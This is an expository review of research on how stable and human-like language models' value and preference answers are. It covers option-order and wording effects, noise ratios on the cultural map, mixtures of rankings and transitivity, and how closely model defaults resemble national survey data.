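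The order of the options still affects newer models, though most of their answers stay the same when it is reversed. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 predict how people with given characteristics would answer. On the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans, reversing the options changed 9.8 per cent of Sonnet's predictions and 10.8 per cent of Haiku's. Repeating the run with another random seed changed only 1.1 per cent of Sonnet's and 2.6 per cent of Haiku's. On the World Values Survey, reversal changed 14.3 per cent of Sonnet's predictions and 22.6 per cent of Haiku's. The models were answering for a described person rather than giving their default answers, but the list of options could affect either kind of answer.

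The way a question is asked often shifts models' answers in a consistent direction. For *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models, using questions from the World Values Survey. All nine chose the last option too often. Larger models were generally more consistent, but rewording the question changed every model's answers.

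*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of how far models endorse authoritarian attitudes, found that reversing the answer options had almost no effect on models' average scores. Scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93, and the mean score rose by 0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.13). This is compatible with the other results, because each model's score averages over many questions and changes in opposite directions can cancel. A ranking of models by overall score may therefore be reliable even when their answers to particular questions change with the order of the options.

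Comparing answers to factual questions with answers to questions about values helps show how much of the instability has to do with values. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) gave models from four families three sets of factual questions and three sets about values or attitudes. They varied each prompt in seven ways and calculated the share of versions that received the most common answer. This share averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for questions about values or attitudes.

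Their figures for reordered options, 0.485 and 0.328, are suspiciously low. When the options move, a model has to change its letter to keep choosing the same answer, so the researchers may have compared letters instead of contents. Without reordering, the averages rise to 0.910 and 0.863. The gap between factual and value questions remains, but most of the instability on value questions also appears on factual ones, where the models plainly know many of the answers. Instability alone therefore cannot show that nothing lies behind a model's answers.

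The effect also depends on the type of change. Replacing words with near-synonyms affected the two kinds of question almost equally, with shares of 0.938 and 0.933. Changing separators, spacing and other layout details affected value questions much more than factual ones, with shares of 0.743 and 0.873 respectively. Layout carries no information about religion or abortion, so this favours the view that format partly determines the answer.

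### Judging cover letters

A model might give unstable answers about values but show steadier preferences when making practical judgements. To test this, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters, mostly for technology jobs, in tones that represent opposite ends of Hofstede's six dimensions. One version of a letter might sound individualist and the other collectivist, with the same content and length. They made 100 pairs for each dimension, 600 in all, and asked the models to rate the letters.

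They then varied four features of the task: whether the models rated the two versions together or one at a time; whether the scale had four, five or six points; whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach; and whether the model had to explain its rating in two or three sentences. The table gives the size of each effect, with "n.s." where the p-value was above 0.05, meaning that an effect at least that large would arise by chance more than one time in twenty if the change made no difference.

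| Dimension | Together or separately | Length of scale | Role | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 (n.s.) | 0.069 | 0.293 | 0.178 (n.s.) |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168 | 0.088 | 0.064 (n.s.) | 0.487 |
| Long-term or short-term orientation | 0.053 (n.s.) | 0.067 | 0.367 | 0.770 |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076 | 0.031 (n.s.) | 0.088 (n.s.) | 0.283 |
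| Power distance | 0.025 (n.s.) | 0.046 | 0.106 (n.s.) | 0.015 (n.s.) |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.338 | 0.298 (n.s.) |

Fourteen of the 24 effects are statistically significant. Ratings on power distance changed only with the length of the scale, while those on indulgence changed with everything except the role. The columns can't be compared because they use different scales. The researchers put joint and separate ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 and ratings on scales of different lengths on one from 0 to 1, while the effects of role are in points of the five-point scale. Average ratings on long-term orientation, for example, ranged from 2.92 to 3.74 across the three roles, which matches a standard deviation of 0.367.

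The first and last columns use a measure with a flaw. For two groups of ratings with means μ₁ and μ₂, which make up shares w₁ and w₂ of the sample, the paper defines the effect as

|w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|

If the groups are equal in size, both shares are 0.5 and the formula gives half the real difference, so the effect of 0.770 would mean a difference of 1.54 points. If the groups are unequal, the formula can give an effect where none exists. For example, if two groups both average 3 but one has 60 per cent of the ratings and the other has 40 per cent, the formula gives |0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3|, or 0.6.

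This may have happened, because the table lists an effect of 0.298 for uncertainty avoidance as not significant but gives a smaller effect, 0.283 for masculinity, a p-value below 0.001. With equal groups, 0.298 would be a difference of 0.6 points. With 100 ratings in each group, a difference that large would be significant even if half the ratings were 1 and half were 5, the widest spread possible. So either the groups were unequal or the calculation departed from the published formula.

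The p-values are less vulnerable to false positives. The researchers calculated them by shuffling the ratings between the groups 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled data gave an effect at least as large as the one observed. Shuffling keeps the group sizes fixed, so an effect caused only by unequal groups appears in the shuffled data too. But unequal groups can make the test miss a real difference in one direction, so some of the effects marked "n.s." may be real.

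The answer labels offer a more ordinary explanation for the effects of scale length. "Very likely" was the top answer on the four-point and five-point scales, where it scored 1, but on the six-point scale it came below "extremely likely" and scored 0.8. A model that answered "very likely" every time, without changing its opinion of any letter, would produce an effect of 0.094, which is larger than any in that column.

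The other changes matter more than the paper suggests. A job applicant and a hiring manager have different interests, and only the hiring manager's prompt described an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", a phrase that might well favour a forward-looking letter. A person who switched between these roles would also judge the letters differently.

Asking for reasons had the most striking effect. Without this request, ratings on indulgence and restraint clustered at 1 (a strong preference for one letter), but with it the most common rating was 4 (a mild preference for the other). The instruction told models to reason before rating, but the template below it put the rating first. A model that followed the template would have chosen its rating before writing any reasons, so the change may come from being told to justify a choice rather than from thinking it through. *On the Credibility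 of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also found that direct and step-by-step prompts lead to different results on the World Values Survey.

It is also unclear what the ratings measured, because GPT-4o both wrote all the letters and served as one of the judges, and a letter in a "restrained" tone may simply be a worse application. The hiring task therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that a claim that models favour, say, indulgent applicants should name the scale, the role and the instructions that produced that result. The reversed lists are better evidence that meaningless changes can alter a model's answers.

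### Separating noise from differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to calculate how much of a model's apparent position on the cultural map is noise. In 2026 they asked twelve models the map's ten questions in English. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten generic descriptions of the respondent to make 30 wordings. The combative prompts told the model to answer "directly and decisively" or to be frank.

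For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten runs of one wording with different seeds, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 wordings. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers to that question. When the ratio is above 1, the model's answers vary more across seeds and wordings than the average answers vary between models.

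For example, when asked to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable homosexuality is, Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, gave answers that varied by 1.95 between seeds and by 1.54 between wordings. The models' averages varied by 2.16, so the ratio is (1.95 + 1.54) / 2.16, or 1.62. Adding the two deviations is deliberately strict. If the two sources of noise are independent, they are usually combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers the ratio to 1.15.

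The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases and exceeded 2 in 14. Three more cases had no ratio because a model refused to answer: Llama 3.1 (8B) on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, on national pride. Reliability differed greatly between models. The ratio was above 1 on nine of the ten questions for Yi-6B, six for GPT-4o, one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Qwen2.5-3B. Claude's figure is a lower bound because its interface has no seed setting and the researchers ran it at deterministic settings, which made its σ_seed zero.

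Despite its name, σ_culture measures the spread among the twelve models' average answers, not the spread among human cultures. If the models all answer a question alike, the denominator shrinks and the ratio rises, even if countries differ widely on that question. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.5, the models' averages by 0.4 and the countries' averages by 2. The ratio is 1.25, which Nguyen and Ahmad would count as a failure, but the variation in the model's answers is only a quarter of the spread between countries. The 49 failures show how often we cannot reliably distinguish one model from the others on a given question. To find out whether a model is closer to Egypt than to Sweden, we would have to compare the variation in its answers with the distance between Egypt and Sweden.

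The stable answers are as informative as the failures. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mistral-7B gave homosexuality the maximum rating of 10 in every valid answer, whatever the seed or tone. The wording of the question does not easily explain this result, at least within the range of wordings tested. Training that strongly rewards one answer could produce this stability, but so could any other source of a firm preference.

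Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less consistent on the same question. Of the 29 other wordings, 25 produced a different rating than the first wording did. Many of the changes must have been small, though, because the standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale. Counting changed answers treats a move from 8 to 9 the same as a move from 1 to 10, which can make a model look far less settled than it is.

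On average across the whole group, both the friendly and the combative prompts moved models towards self-expression and secular values, and the combative ones moved them 0.51 units along the secular axis. Mistral-7B had the largest shift, 2.41 units, but a few questions may account for much of it. Its ratings of the importance of God had a standard deviation of 3.74 across wordings, and only 18 of the 30 wordings produced a usable answer.

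Even so, all ten models the researchers could place on the map fell in its self-expressive half when the tone was neutral. As with the utilities fitted to models' choices, the broad result held even though the exact position changed.

A reasonable paraphrase can change how reliable a question appears. In an earlier round, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" to get around a refusal by AceGPT-7B, and the median ratio for that question was 1.45. When they returned to the survey's wording, "How important is God in your life?", the median fell to 0.95.

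### Whether people are as easily moved

One reply is that people are inconsistent too. Survey designers have long known that the order of options and the phrasing of a question affect people's answers, but we do not conclude that people have no values. If the same things swayed models to the same degree, their inconsistency would be one way they resemble people.

The way a question is asked can also affect people's answers considerably. *Acquiescence bias* is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 per cent for the effect in people. If ten respondents in a hundred switched from "disagree" to "agree" because of it, the average on a 0-to-1 scale would move by 0.10, almost as much as the spread of 0.114 that Khan and colleagues used as their yardstick. A shift of that size in a model's answers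 therefore does not distinguish it from people.

But models do not reliably share this bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes an experiment by Braun with 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, in which models asked in English leaned towards "no". It also summarises work by Tjuatja and colleagues, who tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions and found that the models generally did not reproduce human response biases. Training with human feedback made models less sensitive to changes in the questions that sway people and more sensitive to changes that do not.

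The order of options usually affects people less than it affects models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that people, like the models it tested, choose later options more often than earlier ones, but cites survey research that finds the effect generally modest. The shifts that Khan and colleagues measured in models were larger, often equivalent to moving a third of all answers by one step.

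The comparison is less clear for newer models, because studies of people and models often measure different things. In a typical human experiment, half the respondents see one order and half see the other, and researchers compare the two averages to get a net effect. The 9.8 per cent of predictions that changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a gross figure that includes changes in both directions. If 5.9 per cent moved towards later options and 3.9 per cent towards earlier ones, the net effect would be only two percentage points, which could easily be within the human range.

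Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, giving people and models the same altered instructions. Americans recruited online rated how offensive texts were or identified the emotions in them. Ten people judged each text under each of ten versions of the instructions, and five open models produced 100 answers per text and version. Replacing the labels with a different set changed both people's and models' answers. Typing errors and reversing the order of the labels changed people's answers less than models'.

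People's answers followed the meaning of the instructions more closely than the models' did, since new labels can change what a question means and a typing error normally doesn't. The experiment is limited evidence about values because it tested only text classification. The researchers also chose six of the ten versions by how much they had affected the models, including those with the largest effects, which may exaggerate the contrast with people.

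Order effects also distort comparisons between a model and a country more than comparisons between two countries. If Egyptians and Swedes both slightly favour the last option, that bias largely cancels out when their answers are compared. A model with a stronger or opposite bias will seem to differ from both countries for a reason unrelated to its values.

Researchers can reduce this error by reversing the order of the options in half the prompts and averaging the results, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* does. Tone and role are harder to correct for, because a neutral tone has no opposite to average it against. Researchers have to decide which wordings count as asking the same question, and a model's measured position depends partly on that decision.

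## The view that one model holds several sets of preferences

A language model learns from text by millions of people who disagree with one another, so it might have picked up several ways of ranking the same options. On this view, each ranking is consistent, and the model's answers look inconsistent only because they come from different rankings. Averaging its answers over many wordings may then not make sense, because there is no single position to recover.

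Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, gave an early version of the idea. They compared a language model to a quantum particle, which is in several states at once until someone measures it. In the same way, a prompt brings out one of the many perspectives a model has learned. They first exposed GPT-3.5 to unrelated material, such as a chat about chess or grammar, the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article on jazz or gospel, or questions formatted as C++ code. They then gave it Hofstede's questionnaire and another on ten personal values, such as achievement and benevolence. They shuffled the answer options 50 times for each version so that their order would not explain the results.

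The chats and the formats shifted the model's scores on all 16 values, and the Wikipedia paragraphs shifted 13 of them. For example, formatting the questions as C++ lowered its benevolence score. The shifts were often much larger than the changes psychologists had found in people over eight years of early adulthood.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and even at the time models differed. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) found that Mistral models and GPT-3.5 expressed more stable values across conversations than Llama 2 and Phi did. The results are also compatible with a single set of leanings that C++ formatting pushes in one direction. To show that a model has several perspectives, researchers would need evidence that the answers from each perspective fit together, which a shift in average scores can't provide. Not everyone who uses the metaphor thinks that perspectives are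 values. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) uses "superposition" to help explain regularities in a model's output, which it distinguishes from internalised beliefs.

### How consistent rankings produce a cycle

A voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century makes the idea precise enough to test. Suppose a model has three rankings of the options A, B and C, and uses each a third of the time:

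| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

A ranks above B in two of three rankings, B above C in two, and C above A in two. Each ranking is transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

A model with one ranking and some random noise would behave differently. If it values A above B and B above C, the gap in utility between A and C is the largest of the three, so noise should overturn that preference least often. This gives a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then

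P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

In the voting example, A should beat C at least two times in three. It does so only one time in three, so the violation is 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3.

Mixing rankings cannot produce every possible cycle, however. No single ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these three statements. However the rankings are weighted, therefore,

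P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

In the voting example the sum is exactly at this limit, since three times 2/3 is 2. If a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A each 80 per cent of the time, the sum would be 2.4, and no mixture of consistent rankings could produce its choices.

### Testing seven models

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young looked for such mixtures in seven open-weight models. They used four tasks, each with 50 items, and had the models compare every pair. In one task the models chose which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit, in dilemmas taken from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. In the others they chose the funnier joke, the city with the larger population or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers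 used four wordings, presented each pair in both orders and labelled the options with random letters.

The researchers first tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain the choices. They ordered the items by how often each was chosen, and measured how far every set of three items fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from a single ranking, in which the probability of choosing an item depended only on how far apart the two items were. The real violations were significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained significant when the researchers analysed each wording and each order separately, so mixing prompts did not cause them.

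The test does not rule out a single ranking with unequal noise, like the one that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. For example, if A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 16, 0.125 and 0.125, B beats C 98 per cent of the time but A beats C only 69 per cent of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity by 29 percentage points, even though there is only one ranking.

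A full cycle is harder to reconcile with such a ranking, because unequal noise changes how often the higher-ranked item wins but never makes the lower-ranked one win most of the time. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

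### Counting the rankings

The researchers then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each choice, it draws ranking k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then picks at random, and otherwise it compares the two items' scores, θ, in that ranking. The probability of choosing item i over item j is

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · exp(θᵢₖ) / (exp(θᵢₖ) + exp(θⱼₖ)) ]

The reported effective number of rankings is exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the share of choices that use ranking k. This measure gives less weight to a ranking used once in a hundred choices than to one used in half of them. Two equally common rankings give 2, while a 90–10 split gives 1.38. Asterisks mark fits that did not converge properly.

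| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
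| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

DeepSeek-R1's figure of 4.89 on moral dilemmas is close to the maximum of 5, which means that the model used five rankings about equally often. This figure is among the least certain in the table because, when the researchers tested their method on artificial data generated from known rankings, it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

The human figure comes from three rankings. The most common, with a weight of 59 per cent, favours sparing children and pregnant women. The second, at 26 per cent, favours sparing doctors, executives and people who cross legally, and the third, at 15 per cent, has no clear interpretation. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the most common human one, with a correlation of 0.68.

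A typical person does not necessarily hold 2.57 rankings, because the human choices came from a crowd and the three rankings may belong to different people. In that case, a model with two or three rankings would resemble a population more than an individual. But individuals can also switch between rankings. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the same idea to single people, each of whom made the same choices up to 15 times.

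Holding several rankings can't fully explain the violations either. Gemma 4 violated strong stochastic transitivity on moral dilemmas, even though the fit gave it only one ranking there. On city populations, the fit gave Gemma 3 one ranking and DeepSeek-R1 about three, yet Gemma 3's violations exceeded those expected from noise by a wider margin.

### Several rankings of the same facts

People can reasonably disagree about whom a car should hit, but whether Denver has more inhabitants than New York is a question of fact. Four of the seven models still needed two or more rankings for city populations, so several rankings do not always mean several sets of values.

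The details suggest confusion about particular cities. DeepSeek-R1's main ranking put Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, 41st out of 50, while two other rankings, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, put it third. The model may have learned conflicting information about Denver, or it may sometimes confuse the city's population with its prominence. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and distinguish it from the pluralism they see in the moral dilemmas. But they used the same statistical method in both cases and had no independent check on what any ranking represents.

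A low count is just as ambiguous. Three models had one ranking of half-lives, which the researchers attribute to ignorance, since a model with too little information to produce several competing answers may produce one uninformative ranking. So Gemma 4's count of 1.00 on moral dilemmas is not enough to show that it has settled moral views. The better evidence is that its ranking makes sense and resembles one that people hold.

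The researchers also checked whether extra rankings helped predict choices within pairs they had left out of the fit. The improvement was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Some of the extra rankings in the table may therefore describe quirks of the data.

### Whether the choices fit any mixture

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the mixture idea more directly in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two acts was morally worse, such as a woman throwing her cat across a room or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Each act violated one of seven moral principles. Six groups of acts, each presented in two orders, gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers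 directly.

Seven options can be ranked in 5,040 ways. For each set, the researchers checked whether any weighting of these rankings could reproduce the model's probabilities, and found one for only 13 of the 60 sets. But in 36 sets, a single ranking matched the model's choices at least half the time on every pair.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a mixture, including Gemini, which had not done so in any individual set. Averaged choices can fit a mixture even when the choices in the individual sets do not. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 90 per cent of the time each in one set, and 10 per cent of the time in another. The three rates in the first set add up to 2.7, which is above the limit of 2. Averaging the two sets gives 50 per cent for every pair and a sum of 1.5, which is within the limit. Averaging over the two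 orders can be a sensible correction for position, but the six groups contained different acts, and there is no reason a model should rank them all alike.

This weakens the case for the rankings in the table above, because Chawla and colleagues fitted them to answers pooled over four wordings and both orders. When they analyzed each wording and order separately, the violations persisted, but that analysis did not establish that a mixture explains them.

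The failures in the moral test also need careful interpretation, because the test is very strict when a model is nearly certain. If a model chooses A over B and B over C 99 per cent of the time, and A over C 97 per cent of the time, it chooses C over A 3 per cent of the time, and the sum is 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.03, or 2.01. The model fails despite having an obvious ranking, while a model that chose each option half the time would pass with 1.5. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) saw this effect in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, when they asked 20 models to choose between gambles. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 increased the average number of sets that fitted a mixture from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30, probably because it pushed all the probabilities towards one half.

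The cycles could also come from a single rule. Some of the gambles were ones that the psychologist Amos Tversky had designed to expose a rule people sometimes use, which is to take the larger prize when the chances of winning are close and the better chance when they are far apart. One set runs in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone who follows the rule prefers the larger prize at every step but prefers the last gamble to the first, which completes a cycle. Of the 330 cycles that Song and colleagues found among sets of three gambles, 222 ran in this direction and 108 in the other.

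### Why portfolio choices look more consistent

These results seem to conflict with the near-perfect transitivity that Buchanan and Foster found in portfolio choices. A possible explanation is that their prompts stated everything relevant, so a model could score each portfolio from two numbers. To compare cities, it must recall their populations, and to compare pedestrians, it must decide how much age, profession and obeying the law matter. Stating each city's population in the prompt would be a simple test of this explanation. If the extra rankings disappeared, faulty recall would be the likely cause.

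Describing the options with numbers can't be the full explanation, because each gamble was also described by just two numbers, a chance and a prize. But the gambles were much closer in value than the portfolios. Average winnings in the set described above range only from $1.46 to $1.83, while the portfolios came from a wide grid, with returns from 2 to 18 per cent and standard deviations from 10 to 55. Small inconsistencies are more likely to reverse a choice when the options are nearly equal.

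Much of the remaining difference comes from how the researchers scored transitivity. Song and colleagues counted a set of five gambles as transitive only if all ten groups of three within it were, and about three-quarters of the sets passed. But the 330 cycles came from 6,000 groups of three, so 94.5 per cent of the groups had no cycle, close to most models' scores in the portfolio study. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the portfolio test is harder: its score leaves out groups in which the first two choices already rule out a cycle.

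The portfolio score also depends only on which option a model favours, while strong stochastic transitivity depends on how strongly the model favours it. A model could therefore rank portfolios without any cycles and still violate the stronger condition. The portfolio results show that models can follow one ranking in a simple task, but not that they would pass the test the seven models failed.

### Whether a ranking lasts beyond one answer

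In all the main experiments, each comparison was a separate prompt, so none of them tested whether a model applies one ranking to several questions in a row. If a model drew one ranking at the start of a conversation and kept to it, its survey answers would be as consistent as a single respondent's. If it drew a new ranking for every question, it would resemble the program that draws each answer at random from Egypt's survey results.

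Song and colleagues gave 12 of their models a record of their ten most recent choices before each new one. If earlier choices had committed the models to one ranking, their later choices should have become more consistent. Instead, the average number of sets that fitted a single ranking fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the number that fitted a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7. This is evidence against lasting rankings, though only for gambles and fairly small open models. The record also listed whichever gamble the model had been more likely to choose each time, so it may have combined choices from several rankings.

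An explicit instruction to adopt a persona might select a set of preferences more reliably. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured models' choices between tasks under different personas and trained a probe on the internal activity of the ordinary assistant. The probe also predicted the preferences of other personas from their activity. Personas may therefore share some of the machinery that represents how attractive an option is, even when their preferences differ. If so, a model could work out each persona's ranking from the description in the prompt instead of storing them all separately.

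## How closely a model's default answers resemble people's

How well a model's answers fit together is weak evidence of whether they resemble anyone's in particular, so researchers compare them with people's answers. The two can be alike in one way but not in others. A model may give the same average answer as a population. When researchers repeat a question, its answers may vary as much as people's do. They may vary mainly on the questions that divide people. They may also be correlated in the same way as people's, so that when the model calls God very important it also tends to reject abortion.

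### The same average

Most studies compare only averages. The best-known comparison, by Tao and colleagues, appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024), on the ten questions behind the cultural map. They gave each model ten near-identical descriptions of the respondent, except GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew after they had tried only one. The researchers placed the answers on the axes they had computed from human data and averaged the ten positions. They then repeated this for 107 countries and territories, each time telling the model that it was born and lived there.

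| Model | Nearest country by default | Farthest country by default | Average distance by default | Average distance with the country named | Countries that came closer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | – | – | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
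| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

All five models leaned towards self-expression values. They differed more on the secular axis, where Tao and colleagues found no trend over time. The lean could come from the English prompts, the mix of training text or the values of an American development team, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

GPT-4o's position next to Finland is odd because the default prompts called for the answers of an average or typical human being. The average respondent in the pooled surveys scores about zero on both components, which the map's scaling converts to roughly (0.38, −0.01). A model that had learned the survey results and followed the instruction literally would have been placed near that point.

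Naming a country helped most where the default was far off. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. This is partly because a distance of 0.20 can shrink by at most 0.20 but can grow by much more. Taiwan's distance had more room to shrink, but it also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94.

GPT-4o's default answers were closer to those of real Finns than the answers it gave when prompted to respond as a Finn. So an accurate picture of Finland that the model could use when prompted doesn't explain why its default answers fell next to Finland on the map.

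Studies of newer models also mostly find a Western default, though they disagree about which Western country it resembles. Nguyen and Ahmad placed ten models on the map in 2026, and all fell in its self-expressive half. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries on Hofstede's dimensions, and five of the models came closest to the United States. The closest was DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, whose gaps from the United States added up to 52 points over the six dimensions, compared with 87 for GPT-5. DeepSeek's models were further from China than from any other country in the set, so where a company is based is a poor guide to its model's answers.

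Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2026) that models of every origin leaned towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance. This may explain why the nearest country changes from study to study. A model that is neutral on most questions will be close to whichever countries have moderate averages on the questions chosen, and its few progressive answers will determine which of those countries is closest.

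### An American default and Americans

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether a model given no country answers as it would for an American, and whether its answers resemble Americans' own. These two claims are easy to confuse, but the researchers found much better support for the first.

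The human data come from a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours are in each of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating for each of the 150 combinations. Each model also rated the combinations five times with no society named, and the researchers measured the average gap between these default ratings and the model's estimates for each society.

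In three models, the default answers were closest to the model's own profile of the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, the United States came second, 0.17 points away, just behind Australia at 0.16. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest. When the researchers ranked each model's 90 profiles by how close they were to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st, so the match is not explained by the models treating it as a typical society.

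When the default ratings were compared with people's actual answers, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th of 90. The default ratings are therefore close to a model's predictions about Americans, and those predictions are partly wrong. However, the human samples were not nationally representative. About 70 per cent of participants were students, and the mean age was 28, so a representative American sample might rank higher or lower.

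The match was also closer in some models than in others. GPT-5's default ratings were 0.11 points from its American ratings and 0.19 from the average of all its societies. For GPT-5.4, the distances were 0.20 and 0.30. A typical named society is only about 0.2 points from that average, so GPT-5.4's default was farther from it than a typical society's ratings were. The default was closer to the American ratings than to any other society's, but it wasn't a close match.

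*The Culture Within* (2026) found a similar pattern inside three open models, one each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It measured how far a model's internal activity shifts when the prompt names one of 75 countries. Naming the United States shifted it least in all three models, and naming other English-speaking countries also shifted it less than most. The more a country's name shifted the activity, the more it improved the answers, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. Excluding the English-speaking countries lowered the correlations only slightly, to between 0.40 and 0.59. Either an assumption that the user or the setting is American, or training text that usually doesn't label American practices as American, would produce this pattern.

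Not every measurement singles out the United States. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) lists the countries whose positions were closest to a baseline that appears to name no country. Argentina and Uruguay are among the closest five for GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, and the United States is among them for all but Claude. The measurement uses only a few questions and two axes, so countries with quite different norms can lie close together.

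### Which people within a country

A national average also doesn't show which people within the country a model's answers most resemble. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, instead compared the answers of ten models with those of individuals. They used 47 questions on values and opinions from the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people answered in 29 European countries and Israel. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

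This is about as close to a default as a survey can get. The researchers used no system prompt, did not tell the models to be human and left every setting at its standard value. One set of 21 questions did ask how much a described person "is or is not like you". Each model answered every question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its position. For a question with R possible answers, the similarity between a person's answer a and the model's answer m is

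1 − |a − m| / R

and a person's score is the average over all questions that every model answered.

Average scores ran from 0.581 to 0.745, but they are a poor way to rank models because a model can raise its score by taking no side and answering at the midpoint. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 10. A model that answers 5 is on average 2.7 points away from them and scores 0.75, while a model that answers 8 is 3.5 points away and scores 0.68. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, the two models that tended to answer at the midpoint, had the two highest scores, 0.745 and 0.708.

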